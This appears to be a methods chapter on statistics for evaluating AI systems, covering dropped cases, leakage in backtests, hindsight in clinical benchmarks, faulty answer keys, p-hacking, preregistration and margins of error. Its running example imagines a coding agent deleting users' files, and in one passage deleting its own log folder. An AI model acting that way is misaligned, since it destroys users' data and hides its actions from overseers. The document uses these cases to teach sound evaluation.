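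The same problem arises with harmful behaviour. Suppose the analyst with the 200 transcripts takes the 6 tasks on which the coding agent deleted files, adds an instruction never to delete anything, and runs them again. If the agent deletes files on only 2 of them, the instruction may have helped, or some of the deletions may have happened only by chance the first time. To tell which, she also has to rerun the 6 tasks without the instruction.

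### Cases that dropped out

Some panels leave out cases with incomplete data. This can bias the result if cases with bad outcomes are more likely to have incomplete data.

Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, asked whether agreement among AI forecasters is a sign that their forecast is reliable. Between April and July 2026, a fixed council of ten configurations of Google's Gemini models had forecast the prices of shares, cryptocurrencies and other assets in four batches. Ramdowar compared these archived forecasts with the prices about three months later, and reports how many cases remained after each step:

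| Requirement | Assets | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate asset in one of the four batches | | 1,242 |
| All ten forecasts exist and an outcome is available | 376 | 1,227 |
| The asset appears in all four batches | 233 | 932 |
| The price history before each forecast is good enough | 232 | 928 |

Almost all of the loss comes from requiring each asset to appear in all four batches, which removed 143 of the 376 assets. Ramdowar selected assets for completeness rather than forecast accuracy, but acknowledges that requiring later data limits the panel to survivors. An asset could be missing from a batch because the platform only started covering it in May, or because the company had collapsed, in which case a forecast of modest growth would have been badly wrong.

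The council's average error on the surviving assets was 15.15 percentage points. If five more assets had lost 90% of their value and dropped out, and the council had predicted no change for them, including them would raise the average error to about 16.7 points. Ramdowar's main comparison is less affected by such omissions, because it compares the council with a forecast that no price will change. That forecast had an average error of 14.99 points on the same assets, and collapses would have raised both averages.

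The logs of an AI agent can have the same problem. If a system saves a transcript only when a session ends normally, a session in which the agent deletes its own log folder will never be included in the panel. The analyst can check for this by starting from a list of every session that began and counting the losses at each step, as Ramdowar did. If 220 sessions began and 20 of them left no transcript, her 6 deletions in 200 sessions could be anywhere from 6 to 26 in 220 (2.7% to 11.8%). She can narrow the range if she finds out why the 20 are missing.

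### How backtests leak the answer

The best way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait. Since this can take months or years, many researchers run a backtest instead. They pretend it is an earlier date, ask the model about events that have since happened, and score the answers immediately. The test is fair only if the model has no information from after the pretended date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe how such information gets in through the choice of questions, search results and training data.

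The questions leak information because the researcher has to know the answers in order to score them:

1. The researcher collects questions that people asked at some past date, such as "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" from 2021.
2. She keeps only those that have an answer today, say in 2025.
3. The Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so by 2025 the only answer this question could have is "no".
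4. A model that knows it is taking part in a backtest in 2025 can work this out without any forecasting.

Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for the same reason. Researchers can solve this by keeping a question only if they could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test.

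Other researchers write the questions afterwards, from news reports. Because the news mostly covers things that happened, the questions are skewed towards those events. Some are also questions that nobody would have asked beforehand, such as whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. In one dataset of this type, even weak classifiers got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right by using such patterns. This method also introduces survivorship bias. In 2024, a forecaster could reasonably have been asked about a company's revenue in the third quarter of 2025. If the company closed early in 2025, the correct answer is zero, but a researcher working from later news will probably never think to ask.

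Search results can reveal later events to forecasters that can look things up. Researchers usually restrict the search to pages from before the simulated forecast date, but a website may update a page and leave the old date on it, or show current headlines in a sidebar. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo with a date limit of September 2024. They found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee did not announce until October.

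Even correctly dated pages can leak information through their ranking, because a current search engine ranks them. A search for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 returned articles on US politics, although few people connected that date with politics until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Filtering out pages that obviously contain later information doesn't prevent this kind of leak. It is safer to search a stored collection of old pages with a simple word-matching system, or with a ranking model old enough not to reflect later events. The search results will probably be worse, which is a disadvantage if the researcher wants to know how good the whole system could be.

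The training data are the hardest to check. Developers publish a model's knowledge cutoff to warn users about outdated answers, and it doesn't guarantee that the model knows nothing later. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o. When asked about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year, the model answered that there was no public record of one. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. They don't treat this as proof of later knowledge, because newspapers in October had already discussed a possible November visit and the model could have guessed. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their test of research forecasts, since a model shown only old papers may still have seen newer ones in training.

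The release date is a safer limit on what a model knew than the stated cutoff, as long as nobody has since changed the model or added recent facts to its hidden instructions. Paleka and colleagues also suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. They show that models could have used these leaks, but they have no proof that any of them inflated the published results.

### Estimating how much leakage inflates a score

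Researchers usually check for training-data leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before its cutoff with its scores on later questions. If it does better on the earlier ones, they suspect that it memorised the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, found that this check fails because the same gap can appear when memorisation is impossible. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff, and split each model's questions into an earlier and a later period. Four of the five models still did better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score.

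A model legitimately has more information about the time just before its cutoff. Training data that end in March include that month's opinion polls, which are more useful for predicting an election in April than one in December. This recency effect looks just like leakage, and Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate the two. Suppose a model's average squared error on questions from before its cutoff is 0.15. Without leaked information, its error could have been anything from 0.15 to 1, so leakage could have lowered the error by anything from 0 to 0.85. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't narrow this range.

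Estimating leakage therefore requires information from outside the backtest, such as a reliably known cutoff date. The effect of recency should fade gradually, but a model can memorise outcomes only up to the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error at that date suggests leakage. The size of the jump measures leakage near the cutoff, and leakage on much older questions may differ.

The other option is to compare the model with a control model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the first model's error rises from 0.14 before its cutoff to 0.20 after it, while the control's error on the same questions rises from 0.18 to 0.22. Recency and changes in difficulty account for a rise of 0.04, so the remaining 0.02 is the estimated leakage, and the first model's corrected error before the cutoff is 0.16. This works even if one model is better than the other, as long as recency affects both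 equally. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in one model when they used a better-matched control, but the estimate rose to 0.055 when they deliberately used an old and weak one, GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Zhang and Stadie also work out how much a partly remembered outcome helps. They assume that leaked information moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from the honest forecast to the true outcome. This multiplies the squared error by (1 − w)², so the leak removes a share 1 − (1 − w)², or w(2 − w), of the honest error. For example, if a model would honestly give 30% to an event that then happened, its squared error would be 0.7², or 0.49. A vague memory that moves the forecast halfway, to 65%, removes three quarters of that error, leaving about 0.12. The formula also implies that leakage matters most on surprising outcomes, where the honest error is large.

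They tested their methods by planting leakage. They trained two copies of one open model on the same 95 million tokens of text, apart from one difference. The leaky copy's text included news-style documents that stated the outcomes of some of the questions, while the clean copy's text had the outcomes removed from those documents. On questions with no such documents, the copies did about equally well. With 64 documents per question, the leaky copy's error was 0.063 lower than the clean copy's. The method based on the cutoff found a jump of 0.052 in the leaky copy and only 0.012 in the clean one.

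However, 0.052 was about twice the real average benefit per question, 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the leaky copy also learned to favour "no", which made it worse on questions after the cutoff. A jump at the cutoff is therefore good evidence of contamination, but an analyst shouldn't simply subtract it from the score.

Results on real models are mixed. Four leading models showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs, though the test could reliably detect only jumps of at least 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the case. A separate comparison, using forecasts that other OpenAI models had made in real time, found a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. The same model's jump was only 0.034 in the first comparison, which could be chance, so the size of the effect is still uncertain.

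### Clinical cases written up after the diagnosis

Medical benchmarks often use published case reports, which may also be in the tested system's reference material. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Observed, Curated, Reused*, studied this with programs that rank possible diagnoses by comparing a patient's symptoms with disease profiles in a public database, the Human Phenotype Ontology. These programs are not language models, but their information is easy to trace because each entry in a profile cites its source. When curators add a case report to the database, the patient's symptoms become part of the disease's profile.

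Ahmed and colleagues tested 991 cases from 154 publications, using versions of the database from before and after it first cited each publication. They gave a program 1 point if it ranked the correct disease first, 1/2 if it ranked it second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Given the same symptoms, the main program averaged 0.26 with the older version and 0.84 with the newer one. When they removed from the newer version every entry that cited the publication, the average fell to 0.05.

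That last figure overstates how much the program depended on the report. The removal also deleted facts that other publications supported, and competing diseases had gained new entries in the meantime, so the score fell below 0.26. The main estimate of the report's effect, 0.79, includes this extra drop. When Ahmed and colleagues counted only entries that cited no other publication, the effect was 0.37, which is still very large. In cases whose reports the database had not added, the score rose by only 0.002 over the same period, so the general growth of the database can't explain the result.

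Hindsight is a problem even when nothing has leaked. A doctor seeing a new patient has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, while the author of a case report already knows which findings turned out to matter. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) measured how much a model benefits from findings chosen in hindsight. In one condition, GPT-5.5 had to request findings one at a time. In the other, it first read the completed case without the diagnosis and picked out the most useful findings, and a fresh run of the model then made a diagnosis from those alone. On 181 cases, the model was right 33.1% of the time after three requests and 73.5% of the time with three findings picked in hindsight. With twelve findings, it was right 52.5% of the time when it had to request them and 77.3% when they were picked in hindsight.

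Part of this gap comes from wasted requests, since three requests produced only 2.09 new findings on average. When both conditions had the same number of findings, the hindsight figure was 63.0%, so most of the 40-point gap comes from which findings the model had. Ling's study also selected cases on past success, using only those the model could diagnose from the complete record. The comparison between the two conditions is still fair, but neither figure estimates how often GPT-5.5 would be right about patients in general.

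Ahmed and colleagues recommend keeping test patients out of the training data and their case reports out of the reference material, and limiting that material to what people knew at the time of the decision. An analyst also needs to establish when each finding became available, but the records may not allow this. In one hospital database, rounding dates to the nearest week made it impossible to order 83.3% of pairs of diagnoses.

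### Faulty answer keys

Faulty scoring can also produce a misleading result. In a small example from the ChatGPT study, the coding test checked only whether the model's output would run exactly as returned. The June GPT-4 tended to add text around the code and, as Narayanan and Kapoor noted, lost credit for this whether or not the code was correct.

A larger example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems in which automatic tests check whether a model's solution is correct. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or problem description for 59.4% of the 138 problems. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that rejected correct solutions for not following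 one particular implementation.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited and can't be extended to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI did not pick them at random. They were the problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and a problem with a broken test is especially likely to be among them. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, which is 16.4% of the full 500. This is a minimum, since nobody audited the other 362 in the same way. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a later benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, are broken. That estimate covers the whole benchmark, so it is not comparable with the 59.4%.

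Auditing only a model's failures biases the corrected score upwards. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 problems, but 20 of those passes are wrong solutions that weak tests accepted, and 40 of the 100 failures are correct solutions that bad tests rejected. An analyst who checks only the failures will raise the score from 80% to 88%. If she also checks the passes, she will correct it to 84%. When there are too many items to check, she can draw one random sample from the passes and another from the failures, and ask reviewers to judge the solutions without knowing which model wrote them.

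## Separating planned analysis from choices made after seeing results

An analyst who can see what each version of her analysis would show may settle on the one that gives the answer she expected, without meaning to, and she will usually be able to defend that choice. Hiding which model wrote a solution prevents a similar accidental bias in reviewers, who then can't favour that model.

### The choices open to an analyst

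Suppose the analyst with the 200 stored transcripts wants to know whether a new version of the coding agent deletes fewer files. She runs the new version on the same 200 tasks and compares the results with the old transcripts. She has at least nine choices to make.

| Choice | Some of her options |
|---|---|
| Prompt | How to word the tasks and the agent's standing instructions |
| Decoding settings | How much randomness to allow in the output, how long it may be, how many runs per task |
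| Parser (the program that reads the output) | Whether a delete command inside a longer script counts |
| Refusals | Whether to retry them, drop them or count them as safe |
| Judge model | Which model labels the transcripts, and with what instructions |
| Exclusions | Whether to leave out crashed sessions or ambiguous tasks |
| Subgroups | All sessions, or only long ones, or only one programming language |
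| Metric | Sessions with a deletion, deletions per session or files lost |
| Threshold | How large a difference has to be before she reports it |

With just two options for each of the nine choices, she could run 2⁹, or 512, different analyses. If she uses only stored transcripts, she can't change the prompt or the decoding settings, but the other seven choices still allow 128.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 choices of this kind and uses anchoring, the tendency of people to give estimates close to a number they have just seen, to show how much they can matter. Vaccaro tested nine models with every combination of three system prompts, three distances between the number and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers, which made 2,430 analyses. On her scale, 0 means no anchoring, and people typically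 score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ran from below 0 to above 1. Some of this spread is presumably chance, since each analysis used only one question. But a researcher could have picked results to show strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse, and could have claimed that the finding held across three model families.

Exclusions can change conclusions even when there are good reasons for them. Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, examined a benchmark on Mexican financial regulation in which models answer from retrieved passages of official text. For 35 of 135 items, the passages did not contain all the facts needed for the answer. Hu and colleagues compared eleven models in pairs, and removing those items and two other faulty ones changed whether the difference was statistically significant in 14 of the 55 comparisons. Removing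 faulty items is sensible, but the AI agents that audited the items could see some of the models' answers and whether a judge had marked those answers correct, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

### What searching does to a result

Suppose there is no real difference between the old agent and the new one, and the analyst tests for a difference in eleven ways. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, which means finding a difference that isn't there. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%.

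Analyses of a single panel are rarely independent, because they share the same items and often the same outputs. Positive correlation lowers the 43% chance of at least one false positive. If the eleven tests always agreed, the chance would be 5%, as for a single test. For one-sided tests on normally distributed results, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, it is about 26%. An analyst can keep the chance at or below 5%, however the tests are correlated, by requiring each test to reach the 0.45% level (5% divided by 11).

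To make this correction, the analyst has to know how many tests to count, and she may not. She may have run only one test but picked it after looking at the data, a problem statisticians call the "garden of forking paths". If the data had looked different, she would have picked another test, so she has the same false-positive risk as if she had searched through many tests.

Searching also inflates scores. Suppose a model's true score is 70% under each of eleven prompts, and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points, which is about right for a panel of 230 items. The highest of eleven independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.59 standard deviations above the mean, or about 4.8 points here, so an analyst who reports only the best prompt will report 74.8% on average. If she tries that prompt on new items, it will score 70% on average. The same regression to the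 mean affects panels built from a model's failures.

Here too, correlation reduces the effect. The inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two prompts, so it falls to 3.4 points when ρ is 0.5 and 1.5 points when ρ is 0.9. Prompts tested on the same items tend to succeed and fail on the same ones, so 4.8 points is closer to a worst case for eleven prompts. Even 1.5 points can determine which model scores higher if the analyst tried eleven prompts on the new model and only one on the old.

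### Reused panels and held-out items

A public panel can mislead people even if each team that uses it runs only one analysis. Suppose 20 teams each test a different useless change to a model on the same benchmark. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one team gets a false positive is 64%. That team is also the most likely to publish. Other teams then build on its method, so a trick that worked by luck on these particular items becomes everyone's starting point. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, call this community-wide overfitting to benchmarks. (NLP is natural language processing, the field that studies language models.)

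The usual protection is to hold out part of the panel, make every choice on the rest, and then score the held-out part once. This works only until the analyst acts on the held-out results. If she scores eleven prompts on that part and keeps the best, her result is inflated again. This can happen without planning, when she scores one prompt, is disappointed, rewords it and scores again. Once the items are public, they may also leak into training data.

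A correct prediction about items that have already been examined is weaker evidence than one about new items. Hu and colleagues predicted from their audit that models would score close to 100% on the 98 sound items. A later, preregistered round of tests was consistent with this, and seven of the eleven models got all 98 right. Hu and colleagues say this does not confirm the prediction on unseen items, because the audit had used the same 98.

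Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, kept part of their panel sealed and published how each of their predictions turned out. They used nine behavioural tests to study whether language models can predict their own behaviour. One test measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back, separately for each school subject. They asked each model to predict its own rates and those of "capable AI agents in general".

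For eight of the nine tests, the researchers split the items into a development set and a test set, and chose their prompts and settings on the development set. Before scoring any predictions on the test set, they wrote down thirteen expected outcomes, with numerical limits and the wording they would use if an expectation failed. They then scored the test set once. Nine expectations held, one held partly and three failed.

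Their main claim was among the nine. Questions about AI agents in general predicted a model's behaviour about as well as questions about the model itself, with average correlations of 0.28 and 0.24. Two of the three failures were patterns that had looked convincing in the development part:

| Pattern | Development part | Test part |
|---|---|---|
| A model's predictions fit its own behaviour better than other models' on PropensityBench, a test of risky behaviour | +0.21 | −0.11 |
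| The same advantage on a test of factual accuracy | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Trying the model out on practice scenarios predicts better if their writer has seen the real items | +0.22 | −0.01 |

The top two rows concern the same expectation, that self-knowledge would be concentrated in those two tests. Without the sealed part, Blandfort and Pawar could easily have published this pattern as a discovery about where models know themselves. The third failure was less dramatic. They had expected to show that the most advanced models describe themselves no better than smaller ones do. The difference was only 0.02, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out a real improvement.

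There are two reasons for some caution about the nine successes. Blandfort and Pawar kept the registration in their own code repository, which is weaker proof of its date than registration in an independent registry. The sealed items also came from the same benchmarks as the development items, so the successes don't show that the findings hold for other kinds of behaviour.

### A failed test that stayed failed

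*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows what a researcher can do when the sealed part of an analysis gives the wrong answer. Sion asked whether a language model, just before choosing between two paths in a simple symbolic maze, holds information about the path it will not take. Sion used a probe, a small separate model trained to read this information from the language model's internal activity. The probe had to identify a particular place on the rejected path in both of two related mazes.

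The preregistered criterion required the probe to beat each of four simpler methods by a statistically clear margin. The probe was right on 2.0% of the 293 pairs in the sealed set, slightly below the 2.8% expected from guessing. A method that used only features of the text and the model's choice was right on 19.5%. The probe clearly beat only one of the four methods, which had scored zero, and Sion recorded the hypothesis as "not met".

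The result was unsurprising, because the probe had already done badly on the development data, at 3.0% against 15.6%. Sion could have switched probes before opening the sealed set, but kept to the method already fixed. Afterwards Sion declared the sealed set "consumed", meaning nobody could use it to choose new methods, and labelled all further work on the question exploratory.

That work showed why the label matters. The original probe could not find even names printed in the prompt, so its failure provided little evidence about the language model. An improved probe was right in about 69% of development pairs. If Sion had replaced the old probe and reported only the new figure, the study would have looked like a success. But each maze had only two candidate places at the relevant depth, one on each path, so a control method could identify the place on the chosen path and name the other one.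 This method was right in 81.8% of pairs without reading anything specific to the rejected path.

Sion then redesigned the mazes to prevent this. The probe was right 52.1% of the time in the critical condition, where guessing would give 50%. Sion decided not to build another sealed set, because a test of the planned size would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect this small.

Changing a planned analysis before collecting the data can be justified, because the change can't be chosen to favour a result. While preparing the redesigned experiment, Sion found in simulations that the planned test could report an effect every time even when there was none, and replaced the test before collecting the data.

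### Waiting for the next model

Sion could seal items, as could Blandfort and Pawar, because they still had items that nobody had examined. Researchers working on an old benchmark often have none left. Ordinary preregistration doesn't solve this. Anyone can run an available model in minutes, so filing a plan doesn't prove that the researcher hadn't already seen the outputs.

In the p-hacking experiment with peer reviews and food diaries, Thomas and colleagues used an unseen model instead of unseen items. With this design, a researcher can adjust the procedure freely on current models. She then registers the full procedure, with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs it on the first qualifying model released. The rule must be precise enough for an outsider to apply. Theirs covered general-purpose chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and excluded small and specialised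 versions. They also decided in advance that they would rerun unusable outputs once, exclude any that were still unusable, and report no result for a model with more than 50% unusable outputs.

Some of the 11 configurations pushed towards the false answer. For example, one described polished or generic wording as possible evidence of AI writing. Others looked harmless but still caused errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI-written when it received them one at a time, but labelled between 11% and 13% as AI-written when it received them in batches of ten.

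Thomas and colleagues tested the 14 earlier models and six that came out after the registration. Of those six, only the test of the first, Grok 4.20, was confirmatory. For every configuration that had given a false result on one model, they checked whether it also gave one on the next model with usable output.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| False results, all 20 models | 23 | 44 |
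| Of these, gone on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| False results on the last model before registration | 1 | 6 |
| Of these, gone on Grok 4.20 | 1 | 5 |

The confirmatory run agrees with the larger figures, but seven cases on a single new model can't establish the rate very precisely.

In the diary task, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration gave a false result, so a combination picked at random would avoid one 76% of the time. That is about the same as the 72.7% for configurations that had just given a false result on the previous model. Searching on the old model therefore gained the dishonest researcher almost nothing, which is what the method is meant to achieve. The search did help her in the review task, where her configurations gave a false result again on the new model 26% of the time, compared with 12% for all usable combinations.

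The 53% threshold also makes the diary task a lenient test of p-hacking, since a fair coin gives 53 or more heads in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. Only two of the 184 combinations reached 59%, the level a standard one-sided test on 100 pairs would require for significance. Many of the false results were probably due to chance and should disappear on a new model.

Thomas and colleagues also tested the method against a more strategic researcher. If she registered the configuration with the largest false effect on the current model, or the one that had worked most often so far, the method still blocked at least 60% of false results. If she allowed models from only one company, it blocked at least 50%, though the numbers for each company are small. To check whether the method hides real effects, they resampled the diaries so that the later day really was lower in calories in 55% to 95% of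 pairs. The next model detected these effects about as often as a repeat with the same model did.

There are several things the method cannot fix:

- **False results still occur.** Grok 4.20 gave five false results in 22 combinations, and four of them had not appeared on the model before it. An honest researcher could have registered one of those four. The method prevents her from choosing among results, but it can't make the one she gets correct.
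- **She can register many plans in secret.** If each plan had a 27% chance of carrying over, independently of the others, five plans would give her a 79% chance of at least one success. Registries discourage this by flagging near-duplicates or by making every plan public eventually.
- **The items are still the same.** If all models mistake a certain style of human writing for AI writing, the error will carry over every time. A new model also can't correct a badly chosen panel.
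- **The evidence is narrow.** It comes from only two tasks, both with yes-or-no answers.

Waiting for a better model would not replace registration, because four of the six later models still gave a false result under at least one of the 11 configurations. A researcher who is free to try different configurations could find that result and report it.

### A template for experiments with AI agents

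Vaccaro proposes a registration form for a wider range of studies. She wants researchers to complete it before collecting any data, and it asks for:

- the exact version of each model, the decoding settings, and the limits on output length and retries;
- the full text of every prompt, because small changes in wording can alter the results;
- the history of the pilot work, including how many prompts and models the researcher tried;
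- the main outcome, the statistical test, and the rule for deciding what the result means;
- the judge model and its instructions, if a model does the scoring;
- the treatment of refusals and malformed answers;
- a label for each analysis, confirmatory or exploratory;
- a statement of which outputs, data and code the researcher will share.

The pilot history is the most useful of these for readers. It is fine to try fifteen prompts before registering one, but the registered prompt may have performed best by chance, and readers can allow for that only if they know about the other fourteen.

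The form also allows plans with several stages, if the researcher states the rules in advance. For example, she may plan to switch to harder items if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. To show that a finding is robust, she has to list all the models and prompts beforehand and report every result. This requirement answers a complaint by Thomas and colleagues, who reject robustness checks as a protection against p-hacking because researchers usually choose which checks to report.

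The researcher also has to declare that she hasn't started collecting data. If the model is already available, readers have to take her word for it. Thomas and colleagues' rule about future models gives a stronger guarantee, but it doesn't suit a researcher who wants to study a particular existing model.

Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary, rather than pointless, when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute, because the expense of human studies used to discourage endless searching. She also argues that publishing the code is not enough, because it lets other people reproduce the final analysis but doesn't show them the versions the researcher tried and dropped. As early evidence that preregistration works in the social sciences, she notes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. A reduction in bias would explain this,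 but researchers who register their studies may also be more careful in other ways.

### The case against preregistration in exploratory work

van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, had already proposed preregistration for language research and argued for registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before the results exist. Søgaard and colleagues answered with a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Socart, who is sceptical, and Zeny, who defends the proposal.

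Socart's main worry is that much good research starts without a hypothesis. He mentions a 2019 study in which Pires and colleagues found that what a multilingual language model learned in one language carried over to others, even across different scripts, and best between languages with similar grammar. They could hardly have known beforehand which comparisons would be interesting. Zeny replies that researchers wouldn't have to register exploratory work. Socart doubts this is enough, because if registered studies look more trustworthy and get accepted more often, supervisors will steer their students towards safe hypotheses. Zeny says she would welcome that.

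The two kinds of research can also be hard to tell apart. A researcher who gets an unexpected result can search the literature for someone who predicted it, then present the work as a test of that earlier hypothesis. Socart thinks some freedom to change the hypothesis may even do good. He imagines two researchers, Ann and Bob, who both expect one technique to be the best and find that another beats it. Ann reports the winner as though she had expected it. Bob keeps looking for new datasets until his preferred technique wins. Both mislead their readers, but Ann at least reports what her data showed. Zeny would let Ann relabel her study as exploratory, so that she has no reason to pretend she expected the result.

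Socart's most practical objection, which applies directly to fixed panels, is that a researcher can explore a dataset, register only the hypothesis that worked, and then "test" it on the same data. Zeny suggests registering before anyone collects the data. Socart points out that this would allow only one preregistered study per dataset, while most papers in the field reuse existing datasets. Zeny concedes the point but thinks more new test sets would be good.

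Socart is right about ordinary registration on old data, but analysts can work around the problem. Thomas and colleagues reuse the items and wait for a new model. The analyst with 200 stored transcripts could read a random 100, then register her definitions and hypotheses before reading the rest. Her estimates would be less precise. If the agent deleted files in 6 of the 200 sessions, she would expect only about 3 of those sessions in the unread half, which is too few to test anything but a large effect.

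Many studies would do better to skip registration and label the work honestly. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, surveyed 115 biostatistics articles and argue that most published studies of statistical methods are exploratory, although some look confirmatory. They consider both kinds essential and see a continuum between them, so they ask researchers to state where on it their study falls. A confirmatory study should at least use different data from those that suggested the hypothesis. By that standard, an analyst who notices a pattern in her 200 transcripts can report it as a finding about those transcripts, but she needs other data to test it.

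## Estimating what the panel says about similar items

Another 200 sessions like the ones in the analyst's transcripts might have contained 3 with deletions, or 10, instead of 6. To say anything about such sessions, she has to estimate how much the result would change with a different set of items. Many published error bars leave out this variation.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark described a common mistake in research on language, which he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers tested people on a short list of words, did their statistics as if only the people varied, and then drew conclusions about words in general. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, explain the mistake with a thought experiment that Clark took from an earlier paper. Two experimenters want to know whether people do better with nouns or verbs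 at a task such as typing, when in truth there is no difference. Each experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random and tests many people on them. One finds that people do significantly better with nouns, and the other with verbs. Both results are correct for the words on the lists, but neither supports a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general.

Suppose each list has 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and the average time people need to type a word varies from word to word with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. Even if nouns and verbs in general take equally long to type, the averages for the 20 nouns and the 20 verbs will typically differ by about 32 milliseconds by chance. With enough participants, an experimenter can measure that gap to within 5 milliseconds, so she will usually find a significant difference. Adding participants makes the measurement more precise but doesn't remove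 the gap, which comes from the particular words on her list.

In tests of language models, repeated runs take the place of participants. An analyst who asks a model the same 20 questions 1,000 times each will know its score on those questions very precisely but little about how it would score on others.

In 2024, Ball and colleagues showed how much such choices can matter with GPT-4. They gave it lists containing only two distinct words and asked how often one of the words appeared. They then changed the task in ways that would hardly matter to a person, such as putting the list before the question. Each figure in the table comes from 500 lists.

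| List length | "Mango" and "peach" | "Airedale" and "aspidistra" | "Mango" about 70% of the list | Question reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 91.2% | 70.2% | 96.6% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 29.6% | 30.8% | 76.2% |
| 40 | 12.6% | 7.6% | 17.6% | 21.0% |

For the 48.2% in the second row, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 4.4 points, yet scores on the other versions of the task ranged from 29.6% to 76.2%. The formula accounts only for which lists were drawn, not for the wording or the choice of fruit, so Ball and colleagues treat its result as a lower bound on the real margin. They think scores vary too much to give a yes-or-no answer to whether language models can count. However, they tried only one rewording and one other pair of words, which is enough to show that these choices matter but not to estimate how much the score would vary across all reasonable versions of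 the task.

### Two accuracies and two margins of error

NIST addresses this problem by distinguishing benchmark accuracy (on exactly these items) from generalized accuracy (on similar ones). Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues estimated both for 22 models on three benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026). The two estimates were much the same, but generalized accuracy had wider confidence intervals because another set of similar items would have given a somewhat different score. According to NIST, evaluators often report a single accuracy figure without making clear which of the two they mean.

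Sometimes only the fixed items matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives as examples a driving test whose questions are public and an important open problem in mathematics. But people usually run a benchmark to learn about an ability, so they want generalized accuracy.

Both margins of error come from the same data. Suppose a panel has n items, the model answers each one K times, and p is its chance of getting a particular item right. The average score then has two variances:

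- **On these items:** the mean of p(1 − p), divided by nK.
- **On similar items:** the same amount, plus the variance of p across items, divided by n.

In an example panel of 100 items, a model answers each item 10 times. Its chance of being right, p, is 95% on half of the items and 45% on the other half, so its average score is 70%. The mean of p(1 − p) is 0.1475, and dividing it by the 1,000 runs gives a variance of 0.0001475. The standard error is the square root of that, or 1.2 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or 2.4 points. The variance of p is 0.0625, because p is 25 points away from the average on every item. Dividing this by the 100 items and adding the first variance gives 0.0007725, for a margin of 5.4 points. The model's score is therefore 70%, plus or minus 2.4 points on this panel and 5.4 points on similar items.

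Running the model more often shrinks only the first term, as the table shows for other panels with the same mix of items.

| Items | Runs per item | Margin on these items | Margin on similar items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 7.5 points | 9.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.4 points | 5.4 points |
| 100 | 100 | 0.8 points | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.4 points | 2.8 points |

The second and fourth rows each use 1,000 runs, but spreading them over more items cuts the margin on similar items almost in half. With only 100 items, that margin can never fall below 4.9 points. Miller (2024) used the same split in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* to advise evaluators on the number of runs. Once the first term is much smaller than the second, further runs have little effect.

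The analyst doesn't know p, so she uses q, the share of correct answers she observed on each item. For similar items, she divides the variance of q across the panel by n, which covers both terms. For the panel itself, she averages q(1 − q) and divides by n(K − 1). She uses K − 1 instead of K because q(1 − q) is, on average, slightly smaller than p(1 − p). The panel calculation requires at least two runs per item, so an archive with one answer per item gives only the margin for similar items, which she can use as an upper limit for the panel.

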